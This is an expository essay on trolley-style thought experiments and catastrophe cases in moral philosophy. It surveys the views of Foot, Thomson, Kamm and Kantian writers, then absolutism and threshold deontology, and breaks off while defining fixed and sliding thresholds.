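# Thought experiments that set a moral constraint against the survival of many, and how philosophers judge them

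## How these thought experiments are built

Moral philosophers often test a principle by inventing an emergency and checking whether the principle gives an acceptable answer. The stories are short, with a handful of people, two or three possible acts and a known number of deaths from each. In many of them, a group survives only if someone does something that morality ordinarily forbids, such as killing an innocent person. The best-known stories involve a runaway trolley, and philosophers have argued about them since 1967.

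Consequentialist views hold that the rightness of acts depends in the end only on how good their outcomes are. Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Deontologists therefore believe in constraints, which are moral rules against doing a certain thing to a person even when doing it would produce a better outcome. In *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), Frances Kamm writes that a constraint has priority over the greater good, so an agent may bring about more good only by acts that respect the constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that deontologists typically also believe in prerogatives. A prerogative is a person's moral permission not to do what would be best overall, for example to refuse to give up their own body or life.

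Some of these cases involve a constraint, a limit on what a person may do to someone else. For example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one. Other cases involve a prerogative, a person's freedom over her own life. Suppose five people are drowning and a swimmer could save them only by handing over the life preserver that keeps her afloat. Kamm holds that she may keep it, although giving it up would save more lives and violate no constraint. The well-known case of a violinist who needs nine months' use of a stranger's body also involves a prerogative. The lack of a duty to make such a sacrifice does not by itself make it wrong for others to force it. Kamm points out that we may sometimes draft soldiers who had no duty to enlist.

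In a catastrophe case, keeping a moral constraint would lead to very many deaths, or to the extinction of a people or of humanity. In a survival dilemma, all or most of a group will die unless the group sacrifices or coerces someone, or someone takes a risk. Both are expanded versions of stories that set five lives against one.

### The trolley series

The series began with *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot examined a principle that Catholic writers used to tell permissible operations from forbidden ones. She looked for parallel cases involving adults. In one, rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless a judge produces the culprit of some crime. The culprit is unknown, but the judge can save the five by framing and executing an innocent man. Foot compared the judge with the driver of a runaway tram,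 who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die.

In both stories, the exchange is one life for five. Foot expected readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, and most of them to be appalled by the judge's plan. She also considered a version without a court, in which a private person kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. This is still horrifying, so the corruption of justice cannot fully explain the reaction.

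Foot's other pair of cases is medical. A hospital has one dose of a scarce drug, and one patient needs all of it while five others each need a fifth. Foot thought we would give it to the five, with regret. But we do not think we may kill a man for spare parts, or to make a serum from his body, even if that would save several people. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, disputed the drug case. A doctor who gives the whole dose to one patient who needs it wrongs nobody, she argued, because none of the five can say that he was owed it.

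Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the series its standard form in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Her Transplant case refines Foot's body-parts case. A surgeon whose transplants always succeed has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up, but refuses when the surgeon asks for his organs. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate on him, and that the driver in Foot's case may turn the trolley. She asked people informally, and psychologists have since run surveys.

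Thomson's Bystander at the Switch gives the choice to a passer-by instead of the driver, who has fainted. The passer-by stands next to a switch that would send the trolley down a side track where one man is working. A driver who does nothing drives into five people and kills them, whereas a bystander who does nothing lets them die. Thomson felt that the bystander may still throw the switch, though she conceded that some people feel some discomfort about it. She had used a passenger in the same role in a 1976 paper, which the lecture slides *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote and analyze.

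Footbridge, which Thomson called Fat Man, keeps the onlooker and the numbers but removes the side track. You stand on a bridge over the line next to a very heavy man, whose body would stop the trolley if you shoved him over the railing. Everyone Thomson asked said that you may not shove him. To test whether people object only to the physical push, Kamm replaced it with a button that works a device, and made the driver the one who would press it. She still judges the act impermissible.

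Loop is the last and most awkward case in the series. The side track from the Bystander case now curves back and rejoins the main line ahead of the five. The one man on the side track is big enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five. Thomson thought the bystander was still morally permitted to turn the trolley.

### The proposed dividing lines

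Foot explained these cases by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to inflict injury, from positive duties, which are duties to bring aid. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. When the choice is whether to withhold the drug from one patient to treat five, two positive duties conflict, and again the larger number should be saved. But the judge and the organ-taker would inflict an injury to bring aid, and Foot argued that the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid. It overrides even the strictest duties of aid, so a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children.

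This resembles the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, though the two can classify a case differently. Foot imagined someone who refuses food to a beggar because medical research needs bodies. He only allows a death, but most of us would class his conduct with killing. Later versions of the distinction also divide the ways of bringing about a death into more categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of deontology, some theorists hold that an agent who merely redirects an existing threat from many people to a few, or hastens a death that was about to happen anyway, does not cause a death in the sense that morality categorically forbids. Unlike Foot's theory, such a theory can permit the bystander to throw the switch.

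Critics doubt that doing harm and allowing it differ morally. James Rachels tried to show that they don't by comparing two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other comes in to drown his, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, respond with a pair of cases that Shelly Kagan devised. In one, Ludwig declines to rescue the drowning Sylvia because the rocks would damage his boat. In the other, his boat is about to hit her, and he declines to steer away for the same reason. Ludwig seems much worse in the second case. A factor can evidently matter in one setting and not in another, so Rachels's pair refutes only the claim that killing is always worse than letting die.

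Foot had started from a different distinction, between intending a harm and foreseeing it. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the traditional conditions: the act itself must be good or indifferent, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the good must be weighty enough to justify allowing the bad. Foot illustrated the doctrine's appeal by comparing the tram driver with the judge. If the man on the track finds a foothold and survives, the driver does not jump off the tram and kill him with a crowbar, whereas the judge needs his victim dead and must make sure that he dies.

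Foot still rejected the doctrine because of another hospital case. Making a certain gas would save five patients but release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth, who cannot be moved. His death would help no one, so it is plainly a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. It is also hard to say what counts as intended. In another of Foot's cases, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave as floodwater rises behind him, trapping a party of potholers who have a stick of dynamite. The potholers could claim that they meant only to blow him out of the hole, and that his death was a side effect. Nobody would accept that, but philosophers have not agreed on a rule for when a harm is too closely tied to the plan to count as unintended. Warren Quinn proposed to avoid this problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose, whether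 or not the harm itself is useful.

Quinn's proposal is close to the means principle, that a person may not be used, without consent, as a means of benefiting others. Thomson suggested testing for one necessary part of it by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The surgeon in Transplant could then no longer save his five, but the bystander at the switch still could. The means principle also differs from double effect in how it treats motives. If the bystander hates the workman on the side track and turns the trolley in order to kill him, he acts wrongly on an intention-based theory. A defender of the means principle can say that his act is permissible, however bad he is, because saving the five did not require the workman's body.

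### What Loop separates

Loop gives the same result as Transplant on the vanishing test, because the five die if the one man disappears. So if the surgeon uses his patient, the bystander in Loop uses the workman, and the means principle forbids turning the trolley. Thomson thought it incredible that a few extra yards of track could make a major moral difference, and concluded that the surgeon's use of his patient could not explain why Transplant is wrong. Many philosophers have drawn the same conclusion about double effect, since stopping the trolley with the man's body is part of the plan in Loop.

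That argument is weaker than the ones from Transplant and Footbridge. Thomson reported more discomfort about Loop than about Bystander, and did not report that everybody agreed about it. She relied on the thought that extra track cannot matter. Defenders of the means principle can answer that it matters a great deal if it makes hitting the man a means of saving the others rather than a side effect, and they do hold that the bystander may not turn the trolley in Loop.

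Thomson's own explanation in 1985 was that an agent may kill one to save five if he makes the very thing that threatens the five threaten the one instead, and if the steps he takes do not themselves infringe any stringent right of the one. Releasing fumes to hold up a collapsing ceiling fails the first condition because it brings in a new threat. Shoving a man off a bridge fails the second because a shove infringes his rights even if the trolley then misses him. Turning a trolley onto a side track meets both conditions. The table compares her rule with the others for one life against five.

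| Case | Common judgment | Foot's duties | Double effect | Means principle | Thomson's 1985 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver turns | permissible | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| Transplant | wrong | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Bystander turns | permissible | forbids | permits | permits | permits |
| Footbridge | wrong | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
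| Hospital gas | wrong | forbids | permits | permits | forbids |
| Driver topples a man by button (Kamm) | wrong | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Loop | disputed | forbids | forbids | forbids | permits |

Thomson's rule fits every settled case in the table, but she built it to fit most of them, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should make an exception only for redirected threats.

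### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson withdrew her judgment about the bystander. Kamm and Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, both reconstruct her new argument, which adds a third option. The bystander can now send the trolley toward the five, toward the one workman, or onto a track where he himself is standing. Thomson reasoned that someone who wants to do a good deed, and could make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force it on another person instead. So the bystander may not turn the trolley toward the workman. He doesn't have to turn it toward himself either, since morality does not demand that he give up his life. Thomson concluded that he may let the five die.

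Without the third option, the bystander is back in the original case. Most people would not have chosen their own death, and Thomson held that such a person cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to choose the workman's. A bystander who would have died for the five still lacks the consent of the workman, who is not obliged to be so generous. The driver is different because he will kill five people unless he turns the trolley. If all this is right, Foot's explanation was correct, and Bystander is not a counterexample to it.

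Shaver replies that the argument confuses what an agent is entitled to think of himself with what he may do. If I would refuse to suffer a blackened toenail to save five lives, I could hardly feel entitled to blacken somebody else's to save them, and yet I ought to do it. A defender of Thomson might limit her claim to sacrifices that nobody has a duty to make, which would exclude the blackened toenail, but Shaver is more certain of the judgment about the switch than of the amended principle. Kamm adds a case that seems to me harder for Thomson to answer.

 

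She imagines a rescuer who gives a spare life preserver to five drowning people rather than to one. This is plainly permissible, even though the one has not agreed to die and the rescuer would not have given up a preserver that she needed herself. Thomson's reasoning would rule it out unless killing differs from failing to save in some further way, and the argument would then depend on that difference.

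Few philosophers have accepted Thomson's later view that the bystander must not turn the trolley. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, calls that view illuminating but mistaken. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, reports that William FitzPatrick also defends her earlier judgment that turning the trolley is permissible but not required, while Helen Frowe goes further and argues that the bystander has a duty to turn it.

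### What an author can vary

Every case depends on stipulations, features that the author sets and the reader must accept. Philosophers developed the trolley series by changing these features one at a time, and the same few features recur in cases with far more at stake.

- The number saved. Foot treated cases in which very many lives depend on the killing as a separate question, and left it open. Kamm notes that the structure stays the same if a missile heads for a large city and someone can redirect it toward a country town.
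- Certainty. In life the man on the track might jump clear. Foot recalled the sailors Dudley and Stephens, who killed and ate their cabin boy when adrift without food, and whose rescue came not long afterward.
- The alternatives that the author closes off. Kamm points out that nobody may kill a murderer to prevent a murder if a shot in the leg would do, though killing him may be permissible when it is the only way. A reader who looks for a cleverer escape from a trolley case is changing the case.
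- Whether the victim will die anyway. In one version of the cave story the fat man's head is inside, and he will drown with the rest. Foot thought it reasonable to use the dynamite then, because he dies either way. In the other version his head is outside and he would survive the flood.
- Whether a whole group is at stake. Everyone in a lifeboat will starve unless the others kill and eat one of them, or a tyrant will shoot all the villagers unless they choose one to die. The group can be as large as a people or the human species.

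The last two features often occur together, since a victim who belongs to a doomed group will usually die with it. The cave case in which the man's head is outside is an exception, because everybody behind him would drown and he would live. Deontologists also disagree about cases in which the victim would die with the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology, those who distinguish hastening a death from causing one would permit the killing in the lifeboat, while defenders of the means principle would forbid it, because the others still use the victim's body.

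Thomson also varied the agent's history. In one variant, the surgeon in Transplant poisoned his five patients himself, hoping to inherit from them, and now repents. If they die, he will have murdered five people, and by cutting up the young man he could reduce his victims to one. Thomson thought he plainly may not do this. In another variant, a mayor has invited hospital convalescents to picnic on a disused track and promised them that no trolley will ever come down it. She thought it obvious that the mayor may not break that promise, even to save five workmen, and was surprised to meet people who disagreed.

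### What a case can do in an argument

These thought experiments most often serve as counterexamples. Thomson used Bystander against the claim that killing one is worse than letting five die, since the claim is false as a general explanation if the bystander may turn the trolley. Other cases work by analogy. Foot compared the fat man who will drown anyway with a pregnancy in which mother and child will both die unless a doctor kills the child, and argued that the doctor may act. Such an analogy fails if the two situations differ in some way that matters. A set of cases can also suggest a new principle, as Thomson's suggested her rule about redirected threats. According to the lecture slides on her method, a reader who prefers her principle to Foot's must already accept that no morally relevant difference separates the driver from the passenger.

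Kamm likens invented cases to scientific experiments, in which an artificial set-up makes rival theories give different predictions. Stoner and Swartwood think the comparison is loose at best, because a reader's reaction to Transplant doesn't measure anything outside the reader. The case presents a conflict between two of the reader's beliefs, and it belongs to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other. Neither principles nor judgments automatically take priority. When the two clash, the reader revises one of them, drawing on whatever else she knows about people and the world, and then looks for the next clash. Some philosophers reject the method outright, and Stoner and Swartwood count Peter Singer and Richard Brandt among its critics.

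A case's target belief is the belief its author designed it to challenge. Stoner and Swartwood set three tests for a case meant to dislodge such a belief. Most of the intended readers must be able to reach a definite judgment about the case, they must stand by it after some reflection, and the judgment must conflict with the target belief. Rachels's case of the two cousins passes the first two tests but fails the third for most people, because they never believed that killing is worse than letting die in every case.

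Transplant, for example, challenges the belief that morality requires us to do whatever saves the most lives, which a student may hold without having heard of consequentialism. Readers are expected to judge that the surgeon may not kill the young man. Thomson's stipulations keep this judgment in conflict with the belief. The transplants always succeed, so the surgeon cannot cite the risk of failure as a reason not to operate. No other organs will arrive in time. The young man has refused, so the surgeon cannot appeal to consent. To test the belief fairly, the reader must also assume that the operation has no further effects, such as frightening other patients away from hospitals.

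Deontologists resolve the clash by giving up the target belief. A consequentialist can instead keep the belief and revise the judgment, accepting that the surgeon should operate and treating the revulsion as a mistake. A third option is to revise the belief so that it no longer conflicts with the judgment. Some consequentialists assess rules or character traits by their results, and single acts only by those rules or traits, so the surgeon would be wrong to operate because it would break a good rule against killing patients. Others say that we have a duty not to make the world worse but none to make it better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology, it is doubtful that a consistent consequentialist can justify that restriction, since on her own view more good is always better.

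Someone who gives up the target belief and thinks that the surgeon may not kill one patient for five can still think that he may kill one for a million, and nothing in Transplant is evidence against that view. Foot denied only that the size of the evil must always be our guide. She said she had not argued that we may never injure one person to bring aid to others, whatever the balance of good and evil.

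## The view that the constraint holds whatever the cost

Absolutists answer the question Foot left open by saying that some constraints have no exceptions, so nobody may kill an innocent person even to save a million. *Moral Absolutes*, a survey of the idea, names Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe as notable absolutists.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant endorsed the Latin saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "do justice though the world perish". His own German rendering is milder, saying that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perish from it. He aimed it at rulers, who must not deny anyone his rights out of dislike for him or sympathy for others, and he did not expect the world to end as a result. The saying is therefore weak evidence that Kant would have let humanity die to spare one innocent person. He came closer to that view in *The Metaphysics of Morals*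 (1797), where he rejected the maxim that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish, and added that if justice goes, human life on earth no longer has any value. But he was discussing whether to spare the guilty their punishment, so even this passage applies to catastrophe cases only by extension.

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe wrote that the Hebrew-Christian ethic teaches that there are "certain things forbidden whatever consequences threaten". Her first example was choosing to kill the innocent for any purpose, however good, and she also listed treachery, idolatry and adultery. She complained that the theories of all the best-known English moral philosophers of her day were incompatible with such a ban. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, replies that she misunderstood the history of utilitarianism and how its defenders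 had changed it.

Anscombe also thought that moral obligation had made sense within a framework of divine law, and that people kept using the term after abandoning that framework. Her husband, the philosopher Peter Geach, relied on God more directly. In *God and the Soul* (1969), he considered whether someone might, through no fault of his own, have to choose between two absolutely forbidden acts. Geach said that such a situation is easy to describe, but that God's providence can ensure it never arises. An absolutist without religious belief lacks this assurance and needs another reason to think a constraint could hold whatever the consequences.

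### Why no cost would be high enough

Absolutists have three arguments, which they often fail to distinguish. One appeals to the victim's moral standing. Kant held that whatever has a price can be exchanged for something of equal worth, whereas a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. Suppose the rioters in Foot's case threaten a whole city unless the judge hangs an innocent man. A judge who complies treats the man's life as something others may use if they need it badly enough. If he refuses, the people of the city may die, but he has not treated any of them that way.

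The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who has defended absolutism about torture, thinks the hardest challenge to this argument comes from Jeremy Bentham. According to Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), Waldron describes Bentham as waiting until the absolutist has given his most horrifying account of the forbidden act, then using the same account to argue for committing it. If one act of torture would prevent a hundred others exactly like it, the horror of torture becomes a reason to carry it out. The absolutist can reply that we must respect a person's standing in our own dealings with him, and that violating it now to reduce later violations doesn't respect it. This explains why the victim has a complaint, but it doesn't yet show that nothing could justify wronging him. Someone can accept all of Kant's claims about dignity and still think that preventing a million deaths is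 reason enough to do one person a terrible wrong.

A separate argument concerns what an agent is responsible for. Anscombe held that a man is responsible for the bad consequences of his bad actions but not for the bad consequences of his good ones. Kant said much the same about a householder who truthfully tells a murderer where his friend is hiding. On this view the rioters, not the judge, will have killed the people of the city. The argument is most persuasive when a person makes the threat. If the danger is a flood or a disease, the absolutist can still say that the agent kills nobody by refusing, but he can't point to anyone else who does.

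The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common complaint that such views seem narcissistic, since each agent avoids doing wrong himself while the world becomes much worse. The absolutist's best answer is that the judge refuses for the sake of the man he would otherwise hang, not to preserve his own purity. But this answer makes the argument from responsibility depend on the argument from standing.

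The remaining argument is about protection. Kant considered a proposal to spare condemned criminals who agreed to dangerous medical experiments, and objected that justice ceases to be justice if it can be bought at any price. In *Desanctification of Law and the Problem of Absolutes*, Waldron makes a related complaint that when courts balance rights against the general interest, those rights have become "tractable, negotiable – reasonable". Also, a blackmailer who knows the point at which a constraint gives way knows how many people he needs to threaten, but he has no reason to make a threat if the judge won't yield to any.

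This last point does not apply when the threat is a tidal wave. A constraint that gave way only when a million lives were at stake would also keep nearly everyone as safe as an absolute one. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, objects that Waldron's arguments either depend on religious conviction or support only rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules have the best results. The objection applies directly to the argument from protection. If an unbending rule keeps people safe, that is a reason to teach and enforce it, but it does not show that someone who could save a city by secretly breaking the rule once would act wrongly.

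Waldron also tries to explain why so few philosophers are absolutists. He recalls finding very few who would defend an absolute ban on torture during the controversy over American interrogation methods from 2003 to 2008. He partly blames reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher who uses it treats principles as her own and adjusts them until she is comfortable with the result. Principles that are objective in a deeper sense would not be ours to change. If he is right, a method that most moral philosophers use is biased against absolutism. But a philosopher who stops adjusting her principles needs another way to tell a true absolute from an inherited prejudice. Waldron suggests that we understand absolutes as divine commands or "transcendent givens", which will not help a reader who recognizes neither.

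Commentators disagree about how far Waldron goes. Mendus takes him to hold that some moral principles have no exceptions. Osiel (2012), in *Is Torture Uniquely Degrading?*, says Waldron admits that torture may be morally defensible in the most extreme circumstances and insists only that the law should never permit it. In the *Desanctification* chapter, Waldron accepts that politics involves distasteful acts but denies that this makes every kind of act an option. He has also debated the question with Michael Moore, who thinks that constraints stop applying past a threshold. Their exchange, *How Absolute Are Moral Absolutes?*, appeared in *Death And Anti-Death, Volume 19*, a collection in Thomson's memory edited by Tandy. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Moore co-wrote cites the exchange for the absolutist idea that moral norms have absolute force and not merely great weight.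 If a constraint only had great weight, enough deaths would outweigh it.

### Anscombe on inventing such cases

Anscombe gave the absolutist answer to catastrophe cases and also objected to posing them. She wrote that the point of considering improbable situations seems to be to get someone to decide hypothetically to do something bad. She had no doubt that this makes people readier to consent to similar acts, or to praise those who commit them, when the circumstances aren't desperate. She said of anyone who thinks in advance that executing an innocent man might be an open question, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She was gentler about a person who has the thought in a real emergency, whom she called a normally tempted human being.

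When Anscombe read the paper aloud, someone in the audience raised such a case, in which a government must try and execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. In a footnote, she doubted there was much hope of averting a war by giving in to people who made such a demand. Her main complaint was that the case allows only two courses, compliance and open defiance, when nobody can know beforehand that there are no others. The government might, for example, pretend to comply and arrange for the prisoner to escape.

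Critics reply that Anscombe avoids the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her position a peculiar way of stating Kantian absolutism, motivated by impatience. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), calls her remark about a corrupt mind a paradigm case of begging the question. Anscombe is surely right that a decent person never considers certain acts. Most of us would think worse of a man who had weighed up murdering his aunt for her money, even if he decided against it. But we think worse of him because we already know that the murder would be wrong. In a catastrophe case, whether the act would be wrong is the point in dispute, so a person can't be corrupt merely for raising the question.

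Her prediction that such discussions corrupt people is a separate psychological claim, and she gave no evidence for it. Her argument in the footnote is stronger because there she argues against the stipulations. It gives a real government good reason to distrust anyone who says that only two options remain. But an author can stipulate that the escape would fail, and the question remains. Readers of the Opinio Juris post raised a similar objection about torture, asking how an interrogator could know that his prisoner had the information or would tell the truth. Roger Alford, who wrote the post, answered that whether torture works is a matter of evidence, and that a philosopher has to assume it does to find out whether it is always wrong.

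### What Kantians say about the trolley

Kantians have been more willing to discuss invented cases, and they disagree even about the bystander at the switch. Kant held that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. In *Kant* (2006), Paul Guyer applied this principle to a runaway train heading for a van carrying a family of six. Someone can switch the train onto a track where it will hit a car with one occupant. Guyer concluded that this person must throw the switch, because if humanity is an end, then our duty is to preserve as many instances of it as possible.

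Guyer found support in notes on Kant's lectures, which suggest that the Roman statesman Cato might have been right to kill himself to rouse his fellow citizens to defend their freedom. Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Trolleyology*, replies that Kant's students wrote up these notes after the lectures, and that the passage could instead mean that Cato killed himself to avoid capture by enemies who would have tortured him and used him to make the Romans submit. Kahn's more serious objection is that Guyer's reasoning would also justify pushing the man off the footbridge. Guyer could add the condition that we may preserve more lives only if we use nobody as a mere means, but then he would apparently have to forbid turning the trolley in Loop. Without that condition, only the number of lives matters, and very little remains of an absolute ban on killing.

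Mahon (2021), in *Murderer At The Switch*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that Kant never allowed exceptions to what he called perfect duties, which include the duty not to murder. The duty to help others is imperfect, which means that it leaves us latitude and never requires us to violate a perfect duty. The two duties therefore don't conflict at the switch, and the bystander must leave it alone. Mahon adds that if Kant would not allow a lie to save a friend from a murderer, he would surely not allow killing one person to save five. The workman also has a right not to be killed, whereas the five have no right to the bystander's help.

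Mahon concludes that the bystander would be treating the workman merely as a means, but this does not follow. An agent can infringe someone's rights without using him, and the bystander's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Mahon's case for forbidding the turn therefore has to rest on the duty not to kill, because Kant's ban on using people doesn't apply.

Two other Kantians, Pauline Kleingeld and Samuel Kerstein, accept that the bystander does not use the workman. According to Kahn, both therefore hold that Kant's ban on using people does not forbid turning the trolley, although another part of Kant's ethics might. They disagree about Loop, where Kerstein thinks that turning the trolley is wrong because it treats the workman merely as a means. Kleingeld thinks that whether it is wrong depends on the principle the agent acts on. It is wrong for an agent who is prepared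 to use people without their consent, but permissible for one who would save the five only if this did not involve using anyone. Kahn objects that the second agent's condition cannot be met, because nobody can save the five in Loop unless the workman's body stops the trolley.

These disputes matter to absolutists because an absolute constraint can still cover very little. In Kamm's missile case, an absolutist whose only constraint was the ban on using people could redirect the missile toward the country town, while Kant, as Mahon reads him, would have to let it hit the city. Obeying a narrower constraint leads to disaster less often, but a narrower constraint also tempts agents to relabel what they do, by finding some other purpose for the same act and then saying that they merely foresaw the death. The legal theorist Leo Katz calls this "avoision."

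### When millions will die

However narrow the constraint, an author can invent a case in which a million people die if it is kept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a hidden nuclear device that will kill ten, a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many philosophers reject as absurd any theory that forbids the torture. Even firm opponents of torture often agree. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, believes that the case against torture cannot plausibly be absolutist. *Heaven*, a *UCLA Law Review* essay on what it could mean to call something absolutely wrong, notes that Henry Shue's well-known 1978 attack on torture ends by conceding that torture might in theory be justified.

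Waldron lists five tentative answers. The absolutist may leave the consequences to God. He may assign responsibility for them to whoever set up the situation, as Anscombe did. A third possibility is that the forbidden act taints the good it brings about. That is hard to believe when the good is the survival of a child who knew nothing about the act and whose life seems worth as much as anyone's. Or moral rules may resemble the rules of a game, which players follow without asking whether breaking them would do more good. But the stakes in a game are usually low, and a player who saw a spectator collapse would be right to stop playing. The fifth answer is the threshold view, which gives up absolutism.

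A deontologist can accept that doing right will sometimes have tragic consequences and hold that it is still right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as one of only two plausible responses, the other being to set a threshold of harm beyond which the constraint gives way. The encyclopedia treats the rest as evasions, including Bernard Williams's suggestion that such situations lie beyond morality.

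The absolutist's position is at least consistent. The objection that his theory leads to an absurd conclusion works only if that conclusion is absurd, and he denies that it is. He can add that most people find torturing an innocent person to death unthinkable until a philosopher tells them that enough lives depend on it. But a reader who is sure that the million should live needs a reason to change her mind. None of the three arguments for absolutism seems as certain as her judgment, and the best of them, the argument from standing, does not show that nothing could outweigh the wrong to the victim.

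### Constraints when the agent is unsure

In the cases so far, we are told what will happen. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that absolutism has difficulty with cases where we are uncertain. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. Suppose it is permissible to kill him if he means to kill the ten and absolutely wrong if he is innocent, but you don't know which he is.

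An absolutist might forbid the shot whenever there is any chance at all that the skier is innocent. But there is always some chance, so this would rule out nearly all killing in defense of others. He therefore needs a limit. Suppose that he allows the shot when the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 5%. Now imagine two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group of ten, and each with a 4% chance of being innocent. Both shots fall within the limit. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

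1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

Shooting both is therefore over the limit. The theory permits each shot but forbids the pair, although shooting both is just firing one shot and then the other. A stricter limit would not help. If the limit were 1%, two shots that each carried a 0.8% chance would together exceed it, at about 1.6%.

In a 2008 reply, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued that deontologists should consider the risk to each individual separately. Each skier faces at most a 4% chance of dying innocent, and nobody bears the combined 7.84% risk. This fits the argument from standing, since there is no obvious reason to add up people's risks if the constraint protects them one at a time. But it has the uncomfortable consequence that the limit would permit every shot even if someone shot a hundred such skiers, when they would have a 98% chance of killing at least one innocent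 person and could expect to kill about four.

The absolutist could instead apply the limit to all of the agent's actions taken together. The first shot would then use up most of the allowance, and the second would be wrong. But whether you may save the second group of ten would then depend on what you had done on another slope. A friend with a rifle would be allowed to take the second shot even though you would not.

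One could also say that the constraint covers only what an agent intends, and that mere risks are subject to the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. This works well for a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in which a mining explosion might knock a man into the path of a trolley and so save five people, because the miners would only be risking his death. It does not help with the skier, because you do intend to kill him and are unsure only whether he is innocent.

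A deontologist who accepts thresholds can permit a greater risk of killing an innocent person when more lives are at stake, perhaps a 5% chance to save ten people and a much higher chance to save a city. An absolutist cannot do this without letting the number of lives at stake count against the constraint.

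## The view that the constraint gives way at a threshold

Threshold deontologists agree with absolutists about Transplant but disagree about cases where many more lives are at stake. They think a constraint holds only until breaking it would prevent enough harm.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends very strict rights against being used for other people's benefit. In a footnote, he asks whether such constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and what the resulting structure might look like if they may. He says he hopes largely to avoid the question. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (Ellis 1992) quotes a later remark in which Nozick says he "did not imagine the transition as smooth" and compares it to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden change.

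The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a threshold in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), which concerns an official Israeli commission that had largely defended the interrogation methods of the country's security service. As Alexander (2000) summarizes Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but when enough lives are at risk the act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory. Moore thought the threshold for torturing the innocent was very high. Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, quotes him as saying that almost all the decisions an interrogator really faces, and perhaps all of them, fall short of it. Moore compared the threshold to the top of a dam, since the water can rise a long way without spilling over, and credited the image to Joseph Raz.

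In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson distinguishes infringing a right, which is acting against it, permissibly or not, from violating it, which is infringing it impermissibly. Johnson (2019) points out in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* that absolutists, unlike threshold deontologists, think every infringement is a violation. The distinction allows someone to say that the victim still has his right even when the agent may act against it.

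In her 1995 article *Thresholds for Rights*, Samantha Brennan tried to specify what can count toward a threshold. She wanted to rule out killing someone to spare any number of people a mild headache. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, sets out Brennan's three requirements: enough must be at stake in total, each person whose stake counts toward that total must have at least a certain minimum to lose, and at least one of them must have as much to lose as the person whose right the agent infringes.

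Cook objects with a case in which a million people will each lose a thumb unless someone cuts off one person's arm. Brennan's third requirement forbids the amputation, because no single beneficiary stands to lose as much as an arm. But if one more person's arm is also at risk, the requirement is met, and the million thumbs, which made no difference before, can help to justify the amputation. This is odd, but Cook's alternative has a difficulty too. He thinks that a million headaches count a little in favor of a killing, though probably not enough to justify it. He then needs to explain why a large enough number of headaches would not justify it.

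### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Moore and Alexander wrote together, distinguishes two versions of the view. Let H be the harm that breaking the constraint would prevent, and W the seriousness of the wrong to the victim. On the fixed version, breaking the constraint is permissible when the harm prevented reaches or exceeds a level T that is the same for every constraint:

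H ≥ T.

On the sliding version, the required harm grows with the wrong:

H ≥ k × W.

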